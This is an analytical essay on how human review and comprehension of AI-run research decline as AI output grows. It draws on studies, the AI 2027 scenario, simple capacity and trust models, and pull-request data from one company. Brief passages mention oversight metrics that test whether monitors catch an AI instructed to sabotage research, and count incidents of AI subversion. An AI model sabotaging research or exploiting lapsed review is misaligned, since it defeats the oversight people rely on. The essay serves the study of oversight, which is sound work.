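# Does human understanding of AI research fall as the research speeds up, or only later?

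## What it means for people to understand AI-run research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including making them safer. People did nearly all of it until recently, but AI systems now do a growing part. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. AI R&D automation is the share of this work that AI systems do instead of people. As that share rises, each researcher is responsible for more work that they did not do themselves. Determining when researchers stop understanding that work, if they do, is harder than determining whether they still understand it, because people use "human review" to mean several different things.

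### The work, and how people check it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers choose questions, such as whether a new technique might improve performance or why a model behaves as it does. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. They run the experiments, which for a large model means spreading the computation over many machines, watching for signs of failure and sometimes intervening partway through. Then they interpret the results, which suggest the next questions. AI can contribute to any of these activities, and its role ranges from a program that proposes hypotheses to a team of AI agents that does all four.

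Review takes a different form at each point. When a team chooses a question, review may be an argument among colleagues, or a sign-off before the team commits a great deal of computing power. While an experiment runs, a person reads the logs. Review of the results resembles journal peer review. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated research system that produced 166 papers in its first public deployment. Experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of those papers and rated them markedly more strictly than an automated reviewer did.

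Most of the evidence about human review comes from code, because code has the most formal review and leaves the best records. The usual unit of review is the pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that somebody normally checks before it is merged into the codebase. On GitHub, a widely used code-sharing site, a reviewer reads the changed lines, can comment on any of them, and then submits one of the three decisions listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*: comment, approve or request changes. A project's administrators can require one or more approvals before a merge.

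Engineers at Google describe a fuller code review process in a book chapter on their own practice. The author uploads a change with a description, reviewers comment, and the author revises and replies. They repeat this until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", which asserts that the code does what the author says it does and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must also approve the change, though one person often fills both roles. By Google's account, keeping the code understandable to people as the codebase grows is a more important benefit of review than catching errors.

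### Coverage, substantive review, comprehension and accountability

Review coverage is the share of work that at least one person formally reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed if a human other than its author submitted a formal review. Including reviews by automated accounts could result in high coverage for code that no person had opened. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one software company and found that automated accounts had produced about 38% of the review records.

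Coverage counts an approval regardless of how much attention went into it. He and colleagues therefore separate substantive reviews, in which a person commented on the work, from silent approvals, in which a person approved without writing anything. This distinction is a better indicator of attention but still an imperfect one, because a silent approver may have read every line of a clean change, and a reviewer who objects to a variable name may have missed what the algorithm does. Even careful reviewers may not read everything. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes reviewers who cope with complex changes by narrowing the scope of a review or breaking the code into chunks by difficulty.

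Comprehension is a responsible person's ability to explain, without AI help, what a piece of work does and why. A review log is only indirect evidence of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test it with an audit that resembles the oral examination of a thesis. Independent auditors select a contribution, such as a finished experiment with its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible at short notice. Those people may use software to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. For every question about design, implementation and process, somebody in the room must show a thorough understanding. For findings and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain the trained model's internal behaviour beyond what the field in general can explain. The auditors look for understanding that the team had when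 the work was approved, and discount what it learned while preparing for the meeting. The audit would make understanding something that can be checked, but the proposal has no track record yet.

Under the same proposal, whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for it, however much of it AI performed. Open-source projects have similar policies, which generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). Such rules may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked an automated system more and deferred to it less. But a rule can make engineers answerable for code they have never read. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises,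 corrects its course and approves the output. As Bodkin and colleagues observe, a person can do all of that without understanding the result. They call approval without comprehension meaningless, which is a little strong, since an approval based on good tests still tells us something about the code, though not whether the person understands it.

The four can differ widely. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a week. People approve 80 of them and comment on 25. On Friday, the responsible engineers can explain 40 when asked. Coverage is then 80%, substantive review 25% and comprehension 40%, while the engineers remain accountable for all 100. Comprehension exceeds substantive review here because people also understand work they did themselves.

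### Understanding through doing and through reviewing

Someone who reviews a program doesn't have to make the decisions that its writer made one by one. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had a coding agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each edit. The other had a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so the students wrote or adapted the code themselves. Each student then answered 12 unannounced questions about which elements their own code contained, what a given piece was for, and what would happen if that piece changed.

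Students who used the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but understood it much less. The difference in comprehension was large (Cohen's d above 0.8, meaning that the groups' averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart). The agent had shown them every edit and summarised what it had done, but this did not replace the understanding they would have gained by writing the code themselves. The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better because they started with more complete code, but the advantage reversed once the researchers controlled for each student's performance on the first task.

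The participants in Balepur and colleagues' study were students earning extra credit on a toy project with GPT-4.1, a model now well behind the frontier. A professional who already knows the codebase may learn more from reading a change than a student does. Other studies give weaker evidence that AI help reduces understanding. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports on a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers carried out a learning task, and those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a later test without it. That trial measured how well people learned a skill, whereas Balepur and colleagues measured whether people could reason about their own code. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found small, statistically insignificant declines in comprehension among people who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on an existing codebase. Scores on questions about implementation,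 for example, fell from 67% to 60%. One participant in that study passed all 13 of the task's tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. The size of the loss is uncertain and probably depends on how much of the work the person hands over.

Reviewing work also helps people understand it. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said they now rely on code review less for learning programming techniques, but it still matters for keeping a mental model of the codebase. They also said AI makes that model harder to keep, because changes are larger and more numerous and their intent is often unclear.

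When an engineer gives a task to an agent, they immediately lose the understanding they would have gained by doing it, however the work is reviewed. The engineer becomes the first reviewer instead of the author, and the colleague who checks the pull request becomes the second. Review coverage can stay at 100% even though the work no longer has a human author. An engineer who writes a detailed specification and questions the agent closely keeps some of the understanding that comes from doing the work. The rest can come only from review, and most of the disagreement about when understanding falls is about review.

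### The oversight gap

People can understand fewer of the details of AI-run research without having less control over it. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine-level code and still have it behave roughly as they intend. On this view, control depends on whether people oversee the process as much as it needs.

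Chan and colleagues say that a person or organisation has oversight of AI R&D to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap is the difference between that demand and the oversight people actually achieve. Oversight capacity, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools, affects the gap but doesn't determine it, because a company can have the capacity and fail to use it, whether to save money or through negligence. Because people disagree about how much oversight is enough, Chan and colleagues focus on changes in demand and leave its absolute level open.

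Automation can widen the gap by lowering the supply of human understanding and raising the demand for it. Supply can fall if AI-produced results are harder to follow, for instance because they use unfamiliar mathematics, or if their errors are harder to spot. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge of systems that lets them notice when something is wrong. Time pressure can make people decide carelessly. Demand can rise because AI systems produce more experiments and code per day to check, and they may make more errors than people do. If progress speeds up, each decision also carries higher stakes.

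Automation can also narrow the oversight gap. When AI takes over routine work, researchers have more time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues concede that they may spend it on making models more capable. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that human colleagues do not, and a company can monitor an agent continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves. Better automated tools may take over some of the checking. Less oversight could be needed if AI systems start making fewer mistakes than people. Apart from that last possibility, these benefits depend on people choosing to use the time, logs or tools for oversight, while the growth in the volume of research and the loss of hands-on knowledge tend to come with automation itself.

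Researchers disagree about how much of the checking AI can take over. *The End of Code Review* (2026) claims that human review is already redundant and that agents can meet each of its goals, including the team's shared awareness of its codebase. That last goal is an odd one to hand over, because an agent can write a summary but the team members still have to know the codebase themselves. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises the question of what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it, but also acknowledges that requiring a person to read every line would limit output to what people can read.

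Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track this. Four concern only the extent of automation or the pace of progress: benchmark scores, gains in computing efficiency, the distribution of computing power and capital's share of spending. The other ten are relevant to oversight, some in more than one way.

| Quantity | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Oversight capacity | Trials of whether oversight systems catch an AI under instructions to sabotage research; staff surveys on how far AI helps with oversight; number and performance of researchers |
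| Oversight achieved | Surveys on oversight of AI's part in high-stakes decisions; researchers' time spent on review; defects by level of review; number of researchers |
| Oversight demand | Comparisons of AI-only and human-AI teams; tests for misaligned behaviour; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; defects by level of review; incidents of AI subversion; lists of what AI may do without approval |

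Of the oversight metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies, the record of defects comes closest to measuring the gap itself, but it takes the most effort. A company would take a random sample of pull requests, data analyses and training-run logs and note whether a person reviewed each item, how much AI assisted the review, what defects it had, how serious they were and when they were found. If defects become more frequent while the level of review stays the same, demand for oversight has probably risen. Time tracking is easier, because software would sort what researchers do on screen into categories such as writing code and reviewing AI output, though it could not tell how hard anyone was thinking.

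Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures lag behind the problem and that companies aren't obliged to stop at any value. The 14 metrics also don't test understanding directly, though it is half of Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight.

### Two accounts of the timing

On the proportional account, human understanding falls from the start, in proportion to the rise in AI output. People can check only a limited amount in a given time, so as output grows, each item gets less attention.

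On the delayed account, people review the early output closely and keep pace with it, but their review falls sharply once they have found little wrong and come to trust it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a theory built from practitioners' discussions, gives a reason this decline might then reinforce itself: shallow review leaves developers without the knowledge of the codebase they need for the next review.

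Whether understanding falls as research speeds up or only later determines how much warning people get. If it falls in proportion to output, the loss shows up with the first large rise in output, while people still understand most of the system and can slow down or hire. If the loss is delayed, it comes after months of high coverage and few visible defects, which give people a reason to relax review. Such a record can mislead. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed agent-written code after it merged and found that its overall rate of maintenance was similar to that of human code, but that it needed more bug fixes.

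Problems found late are also harder to fix. Once a flaw has passed from research code into a trained model, the company may have to train the model again, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, and it may never detect the flaw at all. Understanding also takes time to rebuild. They suggest allowing a team two months to recover its grasp of an important system after one person, the resident expert, leaves. If understanding falls only after research has sped up, a laboratory has to test what its people understand while the review figures still look good.

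## The two accounts of timing and the curves they predict

The proportional account is about how much people can read, while the delayed account is about what they do once a system has worked well for a while. Both can be true, and several writers on AI-run research believe both, so the disagreement is mostly about which effect comes first and how large it is. Simple models can help because the two accounts imply different curves for human review as output rises.

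### The argument from volume

With AI agents, developers produce more pull requests, but their colleagues have no more time to review them. *The End of Code Review* argues that this bottleneck grows in proportion to the productivity gain. As long as a person has to approve every change, the review queue limits how fast a company can deliver software. Under pressure from the growing queue, reviewers start approving changes because the code looks correct and the tests pass. The paper proposes handing routine review to an independent agent, so that a person steps in only when the agent is unsure or the change is risky.

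The paper presents no new data, and its claim of proportional growth depends on review hours staying fixed, which is partly up to the company. By its own figures, developers at large organisations spend only 10–15% of their working hours on review, so agents could free up a lot of time for more review.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much text a laboratory running 10,000 AI agents would produce. If each agent produces about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, the total is roughly a trillion a day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day. The agents' output is therefore about 10,000 times what the researchers could read. Global AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if the number of agents grows with it, the ratio will reach about a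 million within four years.

This comparison probably overstates the problem, because most of those tokens are the agents' intermediate work, and nobody reads all of a human colleague's notes either. If only one token in a thousand needed reading, the same researchers could read about a tenth of those that did. The estimate is also for a laboratory that already has thousands of autonomous researchers, so it provides little evidence about the first doubling or two of output, where the proportional and delayed accounts differ most.

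Bodkin and colleagues also think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't follow. They quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. That prediction leaves open how long people can keep up, which depends on how much time they spend on review.

### The argument from trust

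Lermen also makes a case for a delayed loss. Lermen argues that even if people could cope with the volume, they tend to disengage from an automated process that works well and double-check less after the first few rounds turn out fine. AI research may be especially prone to this because it is hard to spot-check. Alarms that flag suspicious behaviour may not help much, since false alarms also make people complacent. Lermen doesn't estimate how many good rounds it takes before people check less.

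Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. After an agent has asked for permission to continue enough times, its user stops paying close attention to what they are approving. When a system rarely needs intervention, its users also lose the ability to engage with it effectively. They connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operators are when they have to intervene. But they also say that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, which is the argument from volume again.

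People may stop checking because they no longer see a reason to, or they may lose the skill to check. Both take time to develop. A serious incident could give reviewers a reason to check again within a day, but lost skill could take months to rebuild.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Lin and colleagues that combines a gradual loss with a sudden one. Human oversight declines as automation increases, and it exists in name only once understanding falls below a critical level, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". On this view, a laboratory could lose understanding steadily from the start and notice no practical difference until it crossed the threshold. Lin and colleagues suggest periodically checking what people understand without AI help, but Bodkin and colleagues say the proposal lacks details on how to apply the idea to companies building the most advanced AI.

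### The sequence in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. The scenario describes what happens to human oversight in enough detail to put the events in order. The multiplier in the table is how much faster the company makes algorithmic progress than it would without AI.

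| Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | What people at the company do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Manage AI assistants that work well under close direction |
| January 2027 | 3 | Each run a team of AI agents |
| March–April 2027 | 4 | Need several days to double-check what the AI does in one day; monitor only a small minority of its output |
| June 2027 | 10 | Work in shifts to keep up; defer to the AI more as its track record grows |
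| September 2027 | 50 | Can barely follow the research |

Volume overwhelms the reviewers in April. The company then uses an older AI model to supervise the newer one, which keeps the human monitors' workload manageable. Deference grows in June, more on strategy, such as how to allocate resources, than on checking code. This sequence is closer to the proportional account, because understanding is already falling when trust reduces it further.

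*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, so it shows what its authors find plausible and is not evidence about timing. Its multiplier measures the speed of progress rather than the amount of output. In March 2027, the company's AI workforce is equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, but progress is only four times faster because coding labour has diminishing returns and other bottlenecks remain. The amount of code to review would have grown far more than fourfold.

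### If review time is fixed

The models from here on are illustrative. They use round numbers to make the reasoning easy to follow, and those numbers are not estimates for any real company.

Suppose a team produces 100 pull requests a week and has just enough time to review them all. If AI multiplies the team's output by *s* and the time for review stays the same, the team can still review 100 a week, so the share it reviews is 1/*s*. That is 50% at twice the output, 25% at four times and 12.5% at eight times.

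Most of the fall in coverage comes early. Coverage falls by 50 percentage points when output first doubles, but by only 12.5 points when output goes from four to eight times its starting level. The number of unreviewed pull requests keeps growing, though, from 100 a week at twice the starting output to 300 at four times and 700 at eight times. Spare time at the start would delay the fall a little, since a team that could have reviewed 150 pull requests a week would keep full coverage until its output had risen by half.

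The team might review every pull request more briefly. If it used to spend 30 minutes on each one, it could spend 15 minutes at twice the output and just under four minutes at eight times. Coverage would stay at 100%, and the loss would probably appear as fewer comments and more approvals without comments. The team could also keep spending 30 minutes on each pull request and let the rest wait. At twice the output, the backlog would grow by a week's worth of reviewing every week, so a pull request submitted after ten weeks would wait about ten weeks. Stable coverage is therefore weak evidence against the proportional account unless review time and queue length have also been stable.

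### If freed time goes to review

People who no longer write code could spend that time checking it. If review originally took a fraction *q* of staff time, reviewing *s* times as much work to the same standard takes a fraction *qs*, and review takes up all the team's time when *qs* reaches 1. If *q* is 20%, the team can review everything until output reaches five times its original level. Beyond that, it can review only a fraction 1/(*qs*) of the output, which is 62.5% at eight times the original level.

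The 10–15% of working hours in *The End of Code Review* implies a later limit, somewhere between about 7 and 10 times.

| Output multiplier | Fixed review time | Elastic, *q* = 20% | Elastic, *q* = 15% | Elastic, *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 83% | 100% |
| 16 | 6% | 31% | 42% | 62.5% |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers already ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But that code may not take eight times as long to review.

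The elastic figures are upper bounds, because staff also have other work. If choosing questions, directing agents and attending meetings take 30% of staff time, a team with *q* at 20% can review everything only until output reaches 3.5 times its old level, and at eight times it can review about 44%. If an AI-written change takes 50% longer to check than a colleague's, the original limit of five times falls to about 3.3 times. Review tools that halved the time per review would double the original limit to ten times.

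Whether the company moves people onto review matters more than any of these adjustments. A team with *q* at 20% that quadruples its output has to spend 80% of its time on review to cover all of it. If the freed time goes to advancing capabilities instead, as Chan and colleagues warn it may, and review stays at 20% of the team's time, capacity is fixed again and coverage is 25%. In general, a team that spends a fraction *f* of its time on review can cover a share *f*/(*qs*) of its output, up to 100%.

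The elastic model gives the curve that the delayed account predicts, flat at first and then falling, but in this model coverage falls because people run out of hours, not because they come to trust the AI. A laboratory whose coverage holds steady for a year and then drops therefore can't conclude from the curve alone that its reviewers have become complacent.

### If clean checks build trust

A reviewer who knows nothing about an AI system's error rate might treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging all possible rates, weighted by that chance, gives an expected error rate of 1/(*n* + 2). This is 50% before any checks, about 8% after 10 clean checks and 1% after 98.

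Skipping a check saves effort but risks a loss if the work is faulty. A reviewer who weighs the two will stop checking when the expected error rate times the loss falls below the effort of a check. If the loss is 100 times the effort, this happens after about 98 clean checks, which takes about 20 weeks at five checks a week and about two and a half weeks at 40.

Speedup therefore shortens the delay, as long as reviewers keep up. If output rises from five changes a week to 40 but people can still check only five, they still need 20 weeks to build trust, and they check only 12.5% of changes in the meantime. The teams that work hardest to keep pace with AI output will be the first to have a record that seems to justify stopping the checks. Faster work may also make each check a greater burden, because a change waiting for review holds up more of the work after it. If that burden doubles while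 the potential loss stays the same, the reviewer stops after about 48 clean checks instead of 98.

A reviewer who stops after 98 clean checks can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but 2% is much harder to rule out. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure, and the same arithmetic applies to checks. If 5% of contributions would fail, 45 audits give a 90% chance of finding a failure and 90 give a 99% chance. If 2% would fail, about one reviewer in seven would still get through 98 checks without finding an error. They would then stop, even though the expected loss from each skipped check would be twice what skipping it saved.

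The calculation also assumes that a check catches every error. If reviewers miss half the errors, the expected error rate after a long clean run is about double what they believe. A record also applies only to the AI system that produced it. If a company replaces its model every three months, a reviewer who does five checks a week and starts again with each model completes about 65 per model and never reaches 98. A reviewer who does 40 a week reaches 98 within the first month. A reviewer who carries the old record over to the new model will stop checking sooner than the evidence justifies.

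An error should lower the reviewer's trust. One failure among *n* checks doubles the expected failure rate to 2/(*n* + 2), so the reviewer would need about 198 checks in total before stopping. Real people may do fewer or more checks than this after an error, and only psychological evidence can show which.

Stakes differ between kinds of work, so reviewers won't stop checking everything at once. At five checks a week for each kind, they would stop after less than four weeks if the loss is 20 times the cost of a check, but only after almost two years if it is 500 times. A footnote to *AI 2027* describes a similar pattern among consumers, who at first oversee everything AI agents buy but later allow small purchases automatically as the agents become more reliable. If this also happens in a laboratory, average coverage could fall gradually even though reviewers stop checking each kind of work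 abruptly. The overall curve would then be closer to what the proportional account predicts than the trust model's curve for any single kind of work.

### How much of the whole system people understand

Review figures describe new work, but a laboratory also depends on everything it built earlier. Suppose its people fully understand a system of 100 units, where a unit is any fixed amount of code or research. AI adds 20 units a month, and people read five of those closely enough to understand them. After six months, people understand 130 of the system's 220 units, or 59%, although they have read only 25% of the new work.

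Understanding falls quickly at first and then more slowly. People understand about 88% of the system after one month, 72% after three and 47% after a year. If nothing else changes, the figure eventually approaches 25%, the share of new work that people read. If 2% of existing understanding is also lost each month because people forget or leave the company, the figure after six months is 53% instead of 59%.

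So even on the proportional account, understanding of the whole system falls more slowly than review of new work. In this example, review coverage drops to 25% in the first month, but people still understand more than half of the system until the tenth. Engineers who feel they still know their codebase may be right, because most of the code they know was written before review coverage fell.

The same lag can hide a sudden collapse in understanding. Suppose people read and understand all 20 new units a month for five months, come to trust the AI, and then stop reading altogether. They still understand 91% of the system one month after stopping, and 59% after seven months. An auditor who picked topics from the whole system would find little wrong at first, even though nobody understood any of the latest month's work. To detect the loss early, a test of comprehension has to sample recent work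 separately.

This model treats every unit as equally important and independent of the others, but units of real code vary in importance and affect each other. One new component that nobody has read may change how all the old ones behave, in which case people understand less of the system than the percentages suggest. If the unread code is a large batch of routine tests, they would understand more than the percentages suggest.

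### When dropping review causes the speedup

So far, output has risen first and review has suffered afterwards. But a cut in review can also come first and cause the rise in output. If a company requires a person to approve every change, it can't merge work faster than people can review it. Suppose AI lets a team write 800 pull requests a week instead of 100, but reviewers can manage only 100. The team still merges 100, so its measured output multiplier is 1. If the company then waives review for most changes, output jumps to eight times its old level, and people's understanding of the work falls at the same time.

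Moving staff onto review raises the maximum output a team can fully review, but there is still a limit. With *q* at 20%, a team that reviews everything can reach at most five times its old output. To reach eight times, it has to leave three of every eight units unread. When coverage falls in the elastic model, the company has chosen speed over review, since it could have stayed at five times its old output indefinitely.

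Waiting time matters as well as working time. *The End of Code Review* reports that developers routinely wait more than 24 hours for feedback on a pull request. Suppose a change once took five days, four to write and one to get through review. If an agent writes it in an hour, the total falls to about 25 hours, nearly five times faster. Almost all of the remaining time is the wait for a reviewer, and removing it would make the change about 25 times faster again. When writing took four days, skipping review would have saved only a fifth of the time, so few people would have argued for it. The delay would most affect research in which each experiment depends on the last.

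A company can give in to this pressure without trusting its AI systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of having a person verify the result. On this account, companies have a reason to deploy work that nobody has verified, and hidden risks build up. For some tasks, checking may be technically possible but not worth the money. A reviewer in the trust model stops checking because the record is good, whereas a company under cost pressure may stop even when the record is mixed or nobody has kept one.

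It is less clear how often review holds teams back. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani discusses data from GitClear, a company that analyses software development, in which developers produced roughly four times as much code but delivered only about a tenth more value. Osmani attributes the gap to review, since a person still has to check all the code. But extra code can also be worth little, in which case merging it faster would not help much. GitClear's Bill Harding acknowledges that even the small gain is partly selection bias, because stronger developers were more likely to be using AI.

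*AI 2027* includes a counterexample. In June of the scenario, removing humans completely would slow research by 50%, because the best of them still contribute judgement about what to try next. A company in that position might still gain some speed by removing people only from review.

### Telling the models apart

Coverage alone won't show which model fits a laboratory. The elastic capacity and trust models both predict that coverage will stay flat and then fall, and a team with fixed review time can keep coverage at 100% by reading less carefully.

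Review hours are more informative. If capacity is fixed, they stay level as coverage falls. If capacity is elastic, they rise until people run out of time. If trust is the cause, they fall even though people have spare time and no backlog. In the reverse order, a change in the review rules should come just before the jump in output, so dates help to identify it.

Substantive review is harder to interpret, because silent approvals can increase during a long stretch without problems before anybody stops paying attention. Where approval is compulsory, trust may never affect coverage, because people keep clicking "approve" after they stop reading. The table shows what each model predicts as output rises, with the reverse order in the fifth row.

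| Model | Coverage | Substantive review | Queues | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity | Falls as 1/*s* from the start, unless reviews get shorter | Falls from the start, even if shorter reviews keep coverage up | Grow from the start if every change needs a full review | Stuck at the old rate if every change needs a full review |
| Elastic capacity | Full until *s* = 1/*q*, then falls as 1/(*qs*) | Holds up until *s* = 1/*q*, then falls | Short until *s* = 1/*q*, then grow if full review stays compulsory | Up to 1/*q* times the old rate with full review |
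| Trust | Full until the clean record is long enough, then drops; stays full if approval is compulsory | Comments thin out during the clean run, then nearly stop | Short, and shorter still once people stop checking | Rises when checks stop, if review was holding work up |
| Stock and flow | Low for new work while understanding of the whole system is still high | Low for new work; older work keeps its earlier review | No prediction of its own | No direct effect, though repairs may slow as fewer people know the system |
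| Reverse order | Drops when the company relaxes its rules | Drops at the same time | Long before the rules change, then clear | Jumps after the rules change |

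## Measuring how much human review each piece of work receives

Testing these models requires records from an organisation whose output rose sharply while people were still reviewing its work. Few organisations share such records. He and colleagues obtained them from a company that has several hundred engineers and sells customer-support software to other businesses. The company gives its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools and wanted a large, rapid increase in their output, though it isn't an AI laboratory.

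### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure of success was merged pull requests per engineer per month, which does not account for review.

He and colleagues combined the company's GitHub history with its logs of AI tool use. The data cover 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, and most of the analysis uses the 564 developers, out of 802, who were active in at least three months. Developers started using AI at different times. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They used this method, called difference-in-differences, because early adopters were already unusually productive, so simply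 comparing users with non-users would be misleading.

The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from a monthly average of 21.2 in January–April 2025. Output barely changed when the goal was announced, but it rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and that company-wide changes over the same period account for the rest of the doubling. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

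The review results are weaker evidence about causes. They form a single company-wide time series with no comparison group, so He and colleagues describe the trends without estimating how much of the change AI caused.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of developers who reviewed colleagues' work grew only 1.5-fold. Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of active developers must also have grown about 1.5-fold (3.1 divided by 2.09), and about the same proportion of them reviewed colleagues' work as before.

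The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive review fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84% and overtook human review within months of the June announcement.

These percentages are shares of a fast-growing total. The table converts them into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests.

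| Human review of the pull request | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| A person approved without commenting | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No person other than the author reviewed it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People commented on more pull requests at the end than at the start, but review coverage fell from 89% to 68%. That drop makes it easy to miss that the number of pull requests no second person had reviewed rose ninefold.

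### Testing the fixed-capacity model

The number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times its earlier level while the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times, so review capacity per pull request fell to 48% of what it had been. If each reviewer had kept doing the same amount of work, substantive review would have fallen from 39% to 19% and coverage from 89% to 43%. Substantive review fell to 21%, close to the prediction, but coverage fell only to 68%, less than half the predicted drop.

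The calculation assumes that all the starting figures describe the same period, which is uncertain. He and colleagues measure the growth in volume from January–April 2025 but don't say which months the 89% and 39% come from. Their supplement reports that substantive review peaked at about 48% of merged pull requests before the June announcement. Starting from 48%, the model predicts 23%, so the observed 21% lies between the two predictions. The choice of baseline can't explain the mismatch for coverage, because a team with fixed capacity could have ended at 68% only if it had started above 100%.

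Figures for individual reviewers show the same pattern. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The averages show it too, though they are noisier because a few people review far more than everyone else. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for commenting and to have silently approved much of the remaining work. In the fixed-capacity model's terms, they partly protected coverage by making reviews shallower.

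The match doesn't explain why commenting stayed fixed. He and colleagues have no record of hours spent on review. They find that developers were active on about one more day a month and did more outside normal hours, but opening more pull requests also creates more recorded activity. The target may be part of the reason, because reviewers were also authors, and an hour spent on a colleague's change didn't add to their own count of merged pull requests. If so, the company could have gotten more review by rewarding it.

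Automated reviewers are another possible explanation for the fall in substantive review. By the end they were examining most pull requests, and if they raised the obvious problems first, people would have had less to add even if they were paying as much attention as before. Comparing pull requests with and without automated review in the same month would help to test this, but He and colleagues don't report that comparison. They do report a large rise in the average number of human comments per pull request after June 2025, which is odd because a smaller share of pull requests had a substantive review. People may have concentrated their comments on fewer pull requests, or some of the comments may be replies to automated reviewers.

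Counting pull requests also understates how much there was to read. Each developer changed about 2.4 times as many lines a month as before. Because the numbers of authors and reviewers grew at about the same rate, each reviewer would have had to read about 2.4 times as much for every change to be read.

### Queues grew before the company bypassed review

Comparing the start and end can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden one, since both can finish at 21%. The order of events helps tell them apart, although He and colleagues describe it for periods longer than a month. The waiting times below run from the first saved change to the merge and are 90th percentiles, so one pull request in ten took longer.

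| Period | Output and AI use | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | About 21 pull requests per developer per month; few labelled as AI-written | Substantive review peaks at about 48% of merged pull requests; those pull requests take up to about 63 hours |
| June 2025 and the following months | The company sets its target; use of Claude Code spreads quickly | Automated review overtakes human review in coverage |
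| Rest of 2025 | Output per developer grows; the AI-written share rises fastest after a new model's release in November | Waits lengthen, peaking near 66 hours overall and 114 hours for pull requests with substantive review |
| January–April 2026 | Output climbs steeply to about 44 per developer per month | Human coverage falls and overall waits shorten; pull requests with substantive review still take about 73 hours |

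During 2025 the company kept sending changes through human review even as reviewers fell behind. In 2026 waits got shorter because more changes skipped substantive review, not because reviewers got faster. Late in the period the company also began using AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests.

This sequence fits a shortage of review capacity better than growing trust. Growing trust should have kept review queues short, but they grew for months. Formal review coverage held steady for a while and then dropped, as the delayed account predicts, but the drop came after a backlog had built up.

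The last few months also resemble the reverse-order model, in which a company relaxes its rules and output then jumps, but the evidence for this is weaker. Output per developer is measured by pull requests opened, so clearing the review queue would not raise it directly, although a developer who no longer has to wait for review may start the next task sooner. He and colleagues don't date the rule change precisely enough to show whether it came before the rise in output.

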